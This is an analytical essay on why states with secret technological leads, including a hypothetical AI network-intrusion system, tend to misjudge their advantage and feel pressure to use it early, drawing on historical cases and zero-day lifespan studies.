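# Secret technological leads: why states overrate them and feel pressed to use them early

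## What a secret lead is, and the argument that it presses states to act

A state has a secret lead when it is ahead of its rivals in a technology and they do not know that the technology exists or how good it is. Japan had one when the Pacific War began. Its navy had started work in 1922 on a torpedo that ran on pure oxygen instead of air. The United States did not learn of it until well into the war, according to the American strategist Bernard Brodie's *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* (1953). Armed Forces Journal's *Secret weapons & cyberwar* (2012), a review of about two dozen secret weapons, gives the finished torpedo a range of more than 20 nautical miles, compared with 7.5 for its American counterpart. When it struck Allied ships, the Allies blamed submarines or mines.

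A state with a secret lead may think it is further ahead than it is. It may also expect its advantage to shrink as rivals catch up or find a defence, and conclude that it should use the new capability while it still works. If states reason this way, secrecy adds to the dangers of the technology itself. It is less clear that they do, since states have also kept secret weapons in reserve, and secrecy can just as well make a state believe it is behind.

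In an invented example, two rival states, Arden and Brevia, are at peace but on bad terms. A defence laboratory in Arden has built an AI system that breaks into military networks. It searches software for flaws, writes code to exploit them and moves deeper into the network with almost no human help. Arden's engineers tested it on copies of Brevia's networks, built from intelligence reports, and it reached the air-defence command in nine trials out of ten. About two hundred people know the system exists. Arden's intelligence service has found no sign of anything similar in Brevia or elsewhere, so it tells ministers that only Arden has such a system and that they should expect rivals to have one within a year.

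Government advisers take this kind of possibility seriously. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research institute, told a Senate committee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which RAND describes as a theoretical AI system that outperforms human abilities, might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that other countries would try to keep any such breakthrough secret, and that the American defence establishment does too little to avoid a surprise.

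### The argument in four claims

The case for thinking that Arden will act too soon goes like this:

1. Secrecy inflates Arden's perceived lead, the advantage that Arden believes it has.
2. Arden expects the lead to fade.
3. Arden therefore prefers to use the system early.
4. A system used early has had less testing, and so is more dangerous.

Each claim can be false even if the others are true, and the sections below test them in turn. There are initial reasons both to believe and to doubt each one.

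Arden estimates its lead by comparing everything it knows about its own programme with whatever its rivals have failed to hide. If Brevia had the same kind of laboratory under the same kind of secrecy, Arden's intelligence report might read exactly as it does now. Secrecy also leaves fewer critics at home. Brodie's example is Asdic, the British device for detecting submarines by sound. Its secrecy prevented any general discussion of its limits, and by his account Britain relied on it too much and neglected to build destroyers and escort ships.

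States overrate their technology even without secrecy. *New Precision Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War* cites the view of Marina Favaro and Heather Williams that faulty expectations of technological supremacy left Russia overconfident of a quick victory in Ukraine. Examples of overconfident states with secret weapons therefore support the argument only if secrecy added to the overconfidence. Ignorance of a rival's laboratories can also make a state underestimate its lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere perception that an adversary is months from an AGI breakthrough could destabilise international order, because rivals will act on rumours. If Arden heard such rumours about Brevia, it might think its lead was tiny or gone.

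States expect a lead to fade because rivals may build the same thing or find a countermeasure, meaning a defence or change of practice that cancels or weakens a capability once the rivals know of it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would respond, for instance by making the boats quieter. Green and Long (2017) recount in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a spy ring gave the secret away, that the Soviets responded as feared, and that the United States needed years to regain even part of the capability.

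A wasting asset is an advantage that loses value with time whether or not its owner uses it. One example is a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws open to attack because those who could repair them don't know about them. The owner of a zero-day can keep it secret and still lose it when the software's maker finds and fixes the flaw. *Technology Roulette* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the broader claim that the spread of a technology "almost invariably closely follows" its invention.

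Some leads do stay secret for a long time. Japan's torpedo programme stayed hidden for about two decades. Much of the worry about an AI race also rests on the belief that a lead will last, which contradicts the claim that leads fade. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes an all-out race driven by the expectation that whoever arrives first will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. A state that expects to stay ahead has a reason to hurry towards the technology but no deadline for using it. Arden feels a deadline only because it believes that its lead is large now and will be gone in a year.

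People often confuse preventive war with pre-emptive attack. A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to be stronger later. Arden would be doing this if it attacked Brevia this spring, with no Brevian attack in prospect, because it feared Brevia would be stronger by next spring. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. Arden would be doing this if it saw Brevia's bombers taking on weapons and broke into the air-defence network that night. The Royal Australian Air Force draws much the same distinction, and ties pre-emption to clearly imminent danger rather than speculation.

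If a lead with a year to run supplies either motive, it is the preventive one, and even that may be weaker than it looks. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* argues that the motive's strength depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a future war is, and its chances of victory. Arden's ministers expect rivals to have the same system in a year. That would put Arden level with Brevia on this one technology, as it was before the laboratory succeeded. Losing the lead would not by itself make Brevia the stronger side. Arden has a real preventive motive only if it thinks that Brevia will overtake it, or that Brevia's system will threaten Arden much more than Arden's threatens Brevia.

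A simpler argument for early use is that a perishable tool is worth using before it perishes. In *The rational timing of surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) asked when a state should risk a means of surprise and when it should save it for a more important event. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) applied the question to computer attacks in *Timing of cyber conflict*. In their model, a capability that is unlikely to last until the next period is worth using at once, even when little is at stake, while one that is likely to last is worth keeping for a crisis. The case for early use therefore depends on the odds that Arden's system will still work next year, and its ministers have only their intelligence service's guess at those odds.

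The rival can feel pressure too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that decision-makers' choices depend on what they believe about a technology, whatever it can really do. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. If Brevia learned of Arden's laboratory, it might attack first.

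The remaining claim is that premature use is dangerous. Use is premature when a state has not yet tested a capability, produced it in quantity or integrated it well enough for it to do its job safely. The CNAS report holds that complex, opaque and novel technologies should be expected to produce accidents, and that the resulting risks cannot be reliably estimated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI capabilities advance unevenly, so a system may miss things people grasp intuitively, and that clever adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced systems. The less a state tests a system, the more of these weaknesses will remain when it is used.

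Some evidence suggests that urgency makes decision-makers less careful. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. The participants faced no real weapon or enemy, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of its strength.

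States can also act both quickly and carefully, up to a point. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, relied on four zero-days that might have stopped working at any time. Axelrod and Iliev infer that its makers were under pressure to use it soon. The makers still took great trouble to hide it, and it went undetected for 17 months. The code then got out of the plant, which they had probably not expected.

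### Fielding, revealing and attacking

"Early use" can mean three things, which are often confused. Arden can field its system, which means giving it to military units, training operators and including it in war plans. It can reveal the system by telling Brevia about it or staging a demonstration. It can also use the system to attack.

A state can rush a system into service and never use it in an attack. Fielding the system is not meant to harm anyone in Brevia, but it does let more people know about it, and if the system malfunctions, it may damage Arden's own networks first.

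A state that reveals a secret weapon gives up surprise in exchange for political effect. Selective disclosure is meant to make a rival doubt its own forces and waste money. An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of two American stealth aircraft, the F-117 fighter and the B-2 bomber, among its successful uses against the Soviet Union. Brodie thought that a state should rarely or never reveal a weapon that the opponent can counter quickly once he knows of it. Arden's system may well be of that kind, and if ministers announce it, Brevia's engineers will start work on a counter immediately.

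An attack uses up some or all of the surprise and may start a war. A state can feel strong pressure to field a system without feeling any pressure to attack with it, so a record of rushed weapons programmes is poor evidence that secret leads cause wars. The participants in the RAND exercises wanted a "more-aggressive response", which falls short of wanting to strike.

### Why militaries keep technology secret

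Secrecy about weapons is fairly recent. Brodie described a nineteenth century in which engineering journals printed cross-sections of the newest naval guns, and the arms maker Krupp invited artillery experts from all the principal nations to its testing ground. Admiral Tirpitz opposed buying submarines for the German navy partly because richer states could pay for the experiments and Germany would get the results anyway. The first warship Britain built in secrecy was the *Dreadnought*, in 1906, and by 1914 every major power hid its new weapons. Brodie thought states had adopted secrecy as unreflectively as they had once practiced openness, but he still put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to disclose.

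States have good reasons to keep new weapons secret. Some weapons are simple and easy to counter, like the chlorine that the German army released from containers in the First World War. Such a weapon is most effective the first time it is used, and secrecy gives the enemy the least time to prepare a remedy. Other weapons, such as a better aircraft, take years of engineering, and a rival cannot copy them just from knowing how they perform. Hiding these avoids prompting the rival to start its own programme and makes imitation harder if it tries. It also conceals the tactical ideas behind the weapon and preserves some of the shock of its first use. Even a temporary secret can be valuable, because delaying a rival's programme by a few years can matter a great deal politically. For this reason, Brodie had little patience with scientists who said that there was no secret worth keeping about the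 atomic bomb.

The F-117 shows what a state can gain from a secret lead. On the night of 17 January 1991, seven F-117s appeared over Baghdad, and Iraq's radar could not detect them. Iraq shot down no stealth aircraft in the whole war, according to CSET's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre. Armed Forces Journal reports that post-war assessments credited the F-117 raids with helping to bring down Iraq's air-defence system, which opened the country to other aircraft and reduced allied losses. Such a large benefit was unusual. The same Armed Forces Journal review, using an admittedly subjective scoring system, found that most secret weapons were useful in a narrow role and that few decided a major operation.

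A clandestine capability is one that works only, or works much better, while the adversary does not know of it. A technique for disabling North Korean missiles through a flaw in their electronics may stop working as soon as North Korea identifies the flaw, whereas a new tank, as Green and Long observe, still works after the enemy has read about it. The owner of a clandestine capability cannot easily boast of it, share it or practise with it in the open.

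### Why software is different

Arden's system would probably be developed from a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models existing at a given time. Such a model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, and the weights are a computer file. This affects how a state can hide the capability and how a rival can copy or counter it. Satellites can count ships and missile silos, but Kreps notes that AI has no such visible indicators, because the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, and a state can conceal code or disclose only part of it. Outsiders may still track a developer's computing power and energy use, but a data centre looks much the same whatever the model inside it can do. A thief who steals the plans of a warship must still build it, whereas one who steals the weights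 has the model itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competitors might always catch up through such theft, provided that they have the skill to run and improve what they took. A rival may need years to develop interceptors or decoys against a new missile, but repairing a software flaw can block an attack as soon as the defender installs the repair. Arden's system is harder to counter than a single flaw, though, because it finds flaws for itself. Even if Brevia repaired every flaw the system had used, the system would look for others. A lasting countermeasure would have to make the networks much harder to break into generally, perhaps with the help of a similar system searching for the same flaws from the inside. How long Arden's lead lasts therefore depends heavily on whether Brevia already has such a system, and Arden has little means of finding out.

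## How secrecy distorts a state's estimate of its own lead

Arden sees all of its own work but only part of Brevia's, so a simple comparison makes Arden look further ahead than it is. Suppose the two states are equal, and each has done 15 units of work on systems for breaking into networks, 10 in the open and 5 in secret. Arden compares its own 15 units with the 10 it can see in Brevia and concludes that it is 50 per cent ahead. Brevia does the same sum and concludes that it is 50 per cent ahead of Arden. The more the two states hide, the more each overestimates its lead. If each hid another 5 units of its existing work, neither would have made any progress, but each would now count 15 against 5 and believe it had done three times as much as the other.

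Arden can avoid this error by using its own secrecy to estimate Brevia's. Arden hides 5 units, so Brevia probably hides about 5 too, and the count becomes 15 against 15. Secrecy therefore makes Arden overrate its lead only if Arden allows too little for what it can't see. If Arden allows too much, for example by supposing that Brevia hides 10 units, it will count 15 against 20 and think it is behind.

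People often neglect what they don't see. Psychologists call this "what you see is all there is", and *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists it among the reasons the American military expects too much of new weapons. The article's example is a briefing on a missile interceptor that focuses on the successful test shots and leaves out the decoys it has never been tested against.

Arden's intelligence service has looked for a Brevian system and found no sign of one. What ministers can infer from this depends on how likely the service was to find a system if one existed. Suppose ministers initially put the chance that Brevia had a system at 50 per cent, and the service would detect an existing system one time in five. In 100 such cases, Brevia has a system in 50, and the service misses it in 40 of them. The service also finds nothing in the 50 cases where Brevia has no system. So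 when it reports no sign, the chance that Brevia has a system is 40 in 90, or 44 per cent, only slightly lower than before. If the service would detect an existing system nine times in ten, the same report would lower the chance to 9 per cent. Ministers who hear "no sign of anything similar" and conclude "only we have it" are overestimating how likely the service was to find a Brevian system.

### Critics, open science and spies

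Some people could correct Arden's count. A university researcher who works on software flaws might know that three foreign groups are one step away from a result without knowing that the secret laboratory already has it, and those who do know may not be allowed to ask her. A commentary in Airforce Technology describes something like this in Israel, where a senior defence official complained that the country's universities had no part in work on cyberattack. It argues that decision-makers usually overestimate the value of what they have and underestimate what others might create.

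The same commentary points out that even the most secret military research grew at some point out of open research, which rivals can also read. Two of the three key technologies in the *Dreadnought* came from commercial inventions, dynamite and the electrical generator. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* similarly traces radar to James Clerk Maxwell's work on radio waves and rejects the idea that one British inventor created it alone. When two states start from the same science and want the same thing, each should expect the other to have some secret work of its own.

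A state that overrates its lead may actually be behind if a rival has stolen its secrets. Suppose Brevia steals Arden's 5 secret units and adds them to its own 15, for a total of 20. Until Arden discovers the theft, it will still count 15 units for itself and 10 for Brevia, and believe it is well ahead.

### The German physicists at Farm Hall

In July 1945 the Allies interned ten German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Before dinner on 6 August, a British officer told Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, that an atomic bomb had been dropped, and Hahn told the others. The *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published by German History in Documents and Images, records that Werner Heisenberg, the most influential scientist in the German uranium project,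 said he didn't believe a word of it. Hahn had thought such a bomb impossible "for another twenty years". The physicists accepted the news only after hearing the official announcement at nine o'clock.

Until that evening they had believed they were far ahead of the Allies in nuclear research (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995, *Bomb Apologetics*). They even thought the Allies would be desperate to buy their reactor research (Wellerstein, 2013, *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*), and apparently never felt the need to check. When they heard how many people had worked on the American bomb, one of them reckoned it was a hundred times as many as Germany had employed.

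The physicists had used their own programme as a guide to the enemy's, which is the very step that corrects the error when two states are alike. Here it caused the error. In June 1942 they had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they could not build a bomb with the resources at hand in less than three to five years, and Germany gave up the attempt. What had looked impractical to them they assumed was impractical for everyone. Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never worked out how much uranium-235, the explosive form of the metal, a bomb would need, because he never believed that anyone could obtain it pure. His estimate that night was about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy found a slip in his arithmetic, and his method actually gives 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. By his own account, an official had asked him about a year earlier whether the Americans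 might have a uranium bomb, and he had said no "with complete conviction". (He also told the story with the opposite answer, Wellerstein notes.)

Germany did have evidence of secret Allied work on fission. Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had noticed the same absence of papers in 1942, when nobody cited his discovery, and concluded from it that the Americans must be working on a nuclear programme.

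Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the listeners transcribed only what they thought important, that the recordings no longer exist, and that almost everything survives only in English translation. Kurt Diebner, who led a separate German research group, said so little that it is hard to tell what he knew. There are also hints that the physicists suspected hidden microphones, and within days they had settled on a flattering account of why they had built no bomb. The transcripts are better evidence of their surprise, which came before that account and made them look foolish, than of their motives. Hahn told Heisenberg that they were second-raters, and Heisenberg agreed.

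### American estimates of the first Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima everyone knew that the United States had the bomb, but the country still tried to keep secret how to make one. Writers often say that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), guessed that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build its own. Forecasts by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were much shorter, but still too long.

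*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these forecasts from 1946 to the Soviet test. One of them, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, survives in full. Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents on the test includes the last forecast, which the CIA issued three weeks after the bomb went off. For comparison, *Time*'s Science section reported in 1949 what Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, two physicists who had worked on the American bomb, had written three years earlier.

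| Date | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 1946 | Seitz and Bethe: any determined nation could do it in about five years | Time |
| October 1946 | CIA: some time between 1950 and 1953 | Steury |
| December 1947 | CIA: doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | Steury |
| July 1948 | CIA: mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable | CIA |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee: by January 1951 | Steury |
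| 24 August 1949 | CIA: same as July 1948 | Steury |
| **29 August 1949** | **The Soviet Union tests a bomb** | |
| 20 September 1949 | CIA: mid-1953 still most probable | Burr |

In July 1948 the CIA thought the American atomic monopoly would most probably last another five years, but it lasted only a little over one. After the Soviet test, the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which is true only if it is measured from the earliest date in the forecast rather than the most probable one.

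The scientists' forecast was more accurate than the CIA's later ones, but by less than people sometimes suggest. Five years from March 1946 is early 1951, which falls inside the CIA's first range and matches the British forecast. Every forecast in the table was too late. This leaves the question of why the CIA's forecasts became less accurate after three more years of work.

Soviet security was very tight, so CIA analysts used the American project as a timetable and tried to work out which stage the Soviets had reached. Prewar geological surveys made them confident that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore, but by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals. The analysts should have become less confident from December 1946, when an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, began reporting that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can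 be used to extract uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The analysts saw the implication and noted that known Soviet ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They still kept their reserve figure, which came from old open sources, instead of revising it to fit the new evidence of what the Soviets were hiding.

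The analysts also discounted espionage. As late as July 1950, after the British had arrested the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, the CIA still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. Burr estimates that espionage saved them a year or two. Without it, the Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, about when Seitz and Bethe would have expected it. Espionage therefore explains much of the error in the early guesses, but the analysts themselves were responsible for the drift towards 1953.

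### Britain, Germany and radar

Before the Second World War, Britain and Germany were both building radar, and influential people on each side doubted that the other had it. Much of the Royal Air Force establishment thought that only Britain had devised it, according to *The Battle of the Beams* (Whipple, 2023). In November 1939, an anonymous correspondent sent the British naval attaché in Oslo a long report on German weapons, including two kinds of radar. R. V. Jones, a scientist in air intelligence, recalled in his 1947 lecture *Scientific Intelligence* that many people took the report for a German plant because they thought no one man could have known so much. The podcast *WW2 How Britain Ignored the Mother of All Secrets* adds that the British were rather dismissive of German engineering.

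On 18 December 1939 German radar picked up a British raid on Wilhelmshaven, and Britain lost more than half of the 22 bombers. According to HistoryNet, Jones was convinced by June 1940 that the Germans had radar, though he knew few details. The RAF accepted that they had it only in February 1941, seventeen months into the war, when a reconnaissance aircraft photographed a German radar station at about the time a British officer first heard one transmitting.

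German intelligence had watched 350-foot towers go up along the English coast and mostly assumed they were for a new communications system. General Wolfgang Martini, the head of the Luftwaffe's signals service, doubted this. Germany was developing radar, so he thought Britain might be doing the same on other wavelengths. That inference corrects the error in the worked example. *First Airborne Elint Collection?*, a declassified American article, describes how he tested his suspicion. In May and August 1939 he sent an airship loaded with receivers along the British coast. The first flight, with Martini aboard, picked up only an unidentified crackling, and the second also failed to collect what he wanted. The crackling may well have been the radar. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, the operators could not tell the British signals from interference, perhaps from the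 electricity grid, and reported no evidence of an active radar system. The British stations had tracked the airship throughout. In the summer of 1940, once Germany could set up listening stations on the French coast, Martini learned that Britain did have radar and was ahead.

Some Germans may have known about British radar. World War II Today's *Enemy Sighted* repeats a story that the Luftwaffe general Erhard Milch told his hosts on a visit to Britain that Germany knew of their radar and thought itself "a jump ahead", but the British officers present did not confirm the story. Even if Milch knew, others might not have. Ten German agencies evaluated information about radar, and they did not work well together.

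Jones came to distrust technical experts' judgement of what an enemy could do. British experts were often better than their German counterparts, he said, but were still repeatedly wrong about new German weapons. When he concluded in 1940 that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets, an authority on radio waves replied that no such beam could bend far enough round the earth to reach an aircraft over England. That opinion nearly stopped the flight that found the beams. Heisenberg had made a similar mistake about uranium. An expert knows which methods his own side has tried and abandoned, and may assume that no one else can make them work. Jones's remedy was to treat experts as a valuable but fallible source of evidence, and to leave the final judgement to someone who could see the rest of the evidence.

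### False fears of being behind

Because secrecy hides a rival's weaknesses as well as its strengths, a state can underrate its own lead as easily as overrate it. Hahn and Heisenberg thought that Germany was ahead in nuclear research, and so did many of the scientists working against them. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and the memoir of the American defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, describes how fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd urged President Roosevelt to act. He approved a programme in October 1941, and at its peak the project cost 0.4 per cent of American national income in a year. Germany had decided in June 1942 not to build a bomb, but the Allies didn't know that and kept racing to build one first.

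The essay calls the race a mistake, which seems too harsh for its first years. German physicists met in Berlin a week after the war began, and one of the men at Farm Hall remembered several of them insisting that the work must be done. There was a real German project to fear until 1942. Even afterwards, a German bomb would have done so much harm that it made sense to prepare for one without thinking it likely. The Allies were wrong about the state of the German programme, but they had no good way to see it. They used their own bombs against Japan, three months after Germany had surrendered.

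The missile gap was a plainer error. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. American missiles failed tests that June and December. In November the Gaither Report, written for the US government, warned of a missile gap. By the summer of 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961. Analysts feared that such a force could destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg, then at RAND, believed the estimates. He writes that he learned in 1961 that the Soviets had exactly four of the missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and secrecy had kept the Americans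 from checking.

The essay gives two more examples, both of states overestimating a rival's weapons. Between 1954 and 1957, American estimates put the Soviet long-range bomber force in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers in response. The Soviets had about 30 of the new M-4 bomber in 1956 and never made more than 93, and the M-4 could not reach the continental United States. After President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 and had the American stocks destroyed, Soviet leaders assumed that the United States was cheating, and partly for that reason built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

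A small error can start a scare. In September 1939, a speech by Hitler alarmed Britain because he seemed to be threatening it with a secret weapon. Jones checked the BBC's record and found that a translator had misread a word and that Hitler had been talking about his air force.

In most of these cases, a state that feared it was behind built more weapons. None of the cases shows this fear leading to a preventive war.

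### What decides which error a state makes

These examples can't show how often either error happens, because people write more about estimates that failed than about those that were roughly right. But they do offer some clues about which way a state will err.

When a rival's programme is secret, a state judges its own lead partly by the last public evidence from before the secrecy began. Hahn had discovered fission in Berlin and published the result, and both sides then assumed that Germany was still ahead. After the public successes of Sputnik and the Soviet missile test, the Americans assumed that the Soviets had a large missile arsenal. The Soviet atomic project had no such public success, and American analysts, who saw poor ore and tight security, assumed that it was slow. A rival can also control what others see. Khrushchev boasted of missiles he didn't have, while Stalin kept quiet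 about a nearly finished bomb to avoid spurring the Americans on.

A state's estimate of its lead also depends on its opinion of the rival. Refugee physicists respected and feared German science. British officials who looked down on German engineering found it easy to dismiss the Oslo report. Neither group had seen inside a German laboratory, so both relied on reputation instead of evidence.

Wishful thinking can also inflate a state's estimate of its lead. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* argues that people hold welcome evidence to a lower standard than unwelcome evidence. It uses this to explain the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will give a permanent advantage because the rival will have no answer. In the early 1970s the United States put several warheads on one missile, each able to hit a different target. American officials assumed that nobody would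 match their skill at miniaturisation for a generation. The Soviets soon did, and because their missiles were bigger, each could carry more warheads. The existence of these warheads was no secret, so wishful thinking can cause this error even without secrecy. Secrecy makes the error harder to correct, because the article's main remedy is independent technical review and a secret programme has few reviewers to call on.

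According to the article, a programme manager's first concern is that the programme survives, so reports on it tend to be hopeful. The same people may still warn about the enemy. An air force can ask for money because its new bomber is superb, and also because the enemy is building hundreds of bombers. Arden's laboratory could tell ministers that its system is a year ahead of anything in the world, and warn them in the same meeting that Brevia will catch up unless the laboratory gets a bigger budget. Both statements help the laboratory, and ministers can't easily check either.

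Past disasters also shape what a state worries about. After Pearl Harbor, American planners spent decades preparing for another surprise attack, and people who fear surprise have reason to assume the worst about what they can't see. But that fear doesn't always lead a state to overestimate its rivals. In the late 1940s, only a few years after Pearl Harbor, the CIA guessed that the Soviet bomb was years away.

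A state that overestimates its lead does not feel pressed to act on it if it also expects the lead to last. The German physicists thought they were far ahead and felt no need to hurry. According to the CIA's 1953 forecast, American leaders had time.

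## How a secret advantage wears away, and when it pays to use it

A lead has a size, which is how much more a state can do than its rivals today, and a duration, which is how long that advantage will last. A state can be right about one and wrong about the other. In 1948 the CIA was right that only the United States had an atomic bomb, but it misjudged how long that would last. Arden misjudges the size of its lead if it ignores the work that Brevia hides. The pressure a state feels to act depends on what it believes about both size and duration.

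A secret lead can end in four ways. A rival may make the same discovery independently, as Britain and Germany each did with radar. A spy may steal the secret. A routine repair may remove the weakness that the capability exploits, as when a software company rewrites part of a program and deletes a flaw it never knew was there. Finally, the owner may give the capability away by using it, because the victim can examine what happened. (Exposure through use isn't certain, as Japan's oxygen torpedo showed.)

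The owner fully controls only the last of these. Arden can avoid exposing its system by leaving it unused, but something else may end its lead first.

### How long a software flaw stays secret

Researchers have measured how long zero-days last, which is much harder to do for secret weapons. The key quantity is persistence, the probability that an unused capability will still work in the next period, usually a year. Axelrod and Iliev cited a finding that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. They concluded that a capability built on such flaws would have a persistence close to 1. On those figures, its owner has almost no reason to use it early.

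*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), had better data. It used records from 2002 to 2016 of more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of such flaws. Over half of the exploits were still unknown to the public. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after someone discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted longer than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the stock in a typical year, and 40 per cent over all 14 years. If exploits expired at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean a persistence of about 0.87.

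An owner can't easily tell which of its exploits will last. Ablon and Bogart compared flaws by type, by platform and by whether the source code was public, and none of these clearly predicted how long a flaw would last. However, their data included too few deaths to rule out a connection. Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders had shorter lives, averaging 1.4 years, which would mean a persistence of about 0.5.

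Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery. They examined 2,679 serious flaws in four pieces of software and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox, 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system and 3.5 per cent for the encryption library OpenSSL, where the sample was only 57 flaws. These rates are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a company has published a repair.

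Rediscovery also tends to come early if it comes at all. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This is partly because rediscoveries are no longer counted once a flaw is repaired, but Ablon and Bogart found that the exploits that died often did so in their first year. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for three years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. A zero-day may therefore be most at risk just after its owner finds it, and safer if it survives the first year.

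The two studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Herr and colleagues looked at flaws that people chose to report, often for a reward, in software that many people were searching. The RAND study measured how often flaws that a private group had kept secret became public. Arden should worry most that Brevia's intelligence service will find the same flaw and tell nobody, and neither study measured how often that kind of discovery happens. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this criticism of the RAND study. Arden's capability might still work after such a discovery, but Brevia would have it too and could use the flaw against Arden's own computers.

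One leak provides a small piece of evidence about flaws that a government has kept secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers released US National Security Agency tools, including five serious flaws. Somebody else had already used one of the five, and the maker of the affected product had fixed it. Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into this 20 per cent rate because there are so few cases and nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

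People who sell exploits may see them last for less time. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes an executive at the firm Exodus who put the average shelf life closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years. If he is right, persistence is only about 0.37. Informed estimates for the same kind of capability therefore run from below 0.4 to nearly 1. All of them date from before AI systems could search for flaws on a large scale, which may have shortened the life of exploits.

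An attack that needs several flaws is more fragile than any one of them. If an attack depends on four zero-days, and each has an 87 per cent chance of still working a year later, the chance that all four still work is 0.87^4, or about 57 per cent, assuming the flaws stop working independently of one another. So even if Arden's ministers hear that a typical zero-day lasts seven years, they may be right to expect an attack that needs several to fail much sooner.

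### Why complex weapons are harder to copy

A lead can also last after the secret is out. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying an advanced weapon now takes rivals so long that even stealing the plans doesn't close the gap.

To catch up cheaply, an imitator must already have most of the industry and skill it needs, and the innovator's know-how must spread easily. Both conditions held a century ago. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-made, and by 1912–13 Japan was commissioning battleships that were faster and heavier than Britain's. Germany also quickly closed the gap with the *Dreadnought*.

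Weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Each extra part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Engineers learn to find and fix these faults through long experience, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. The former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line Gilli and Gilli quote in War on the Rocks.

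The main modern evidence is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. China had access to foreign technology through trade and investment and spied on a huge scale, so if copying were easy anywhere, it should have been easy there. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers didn't know why.

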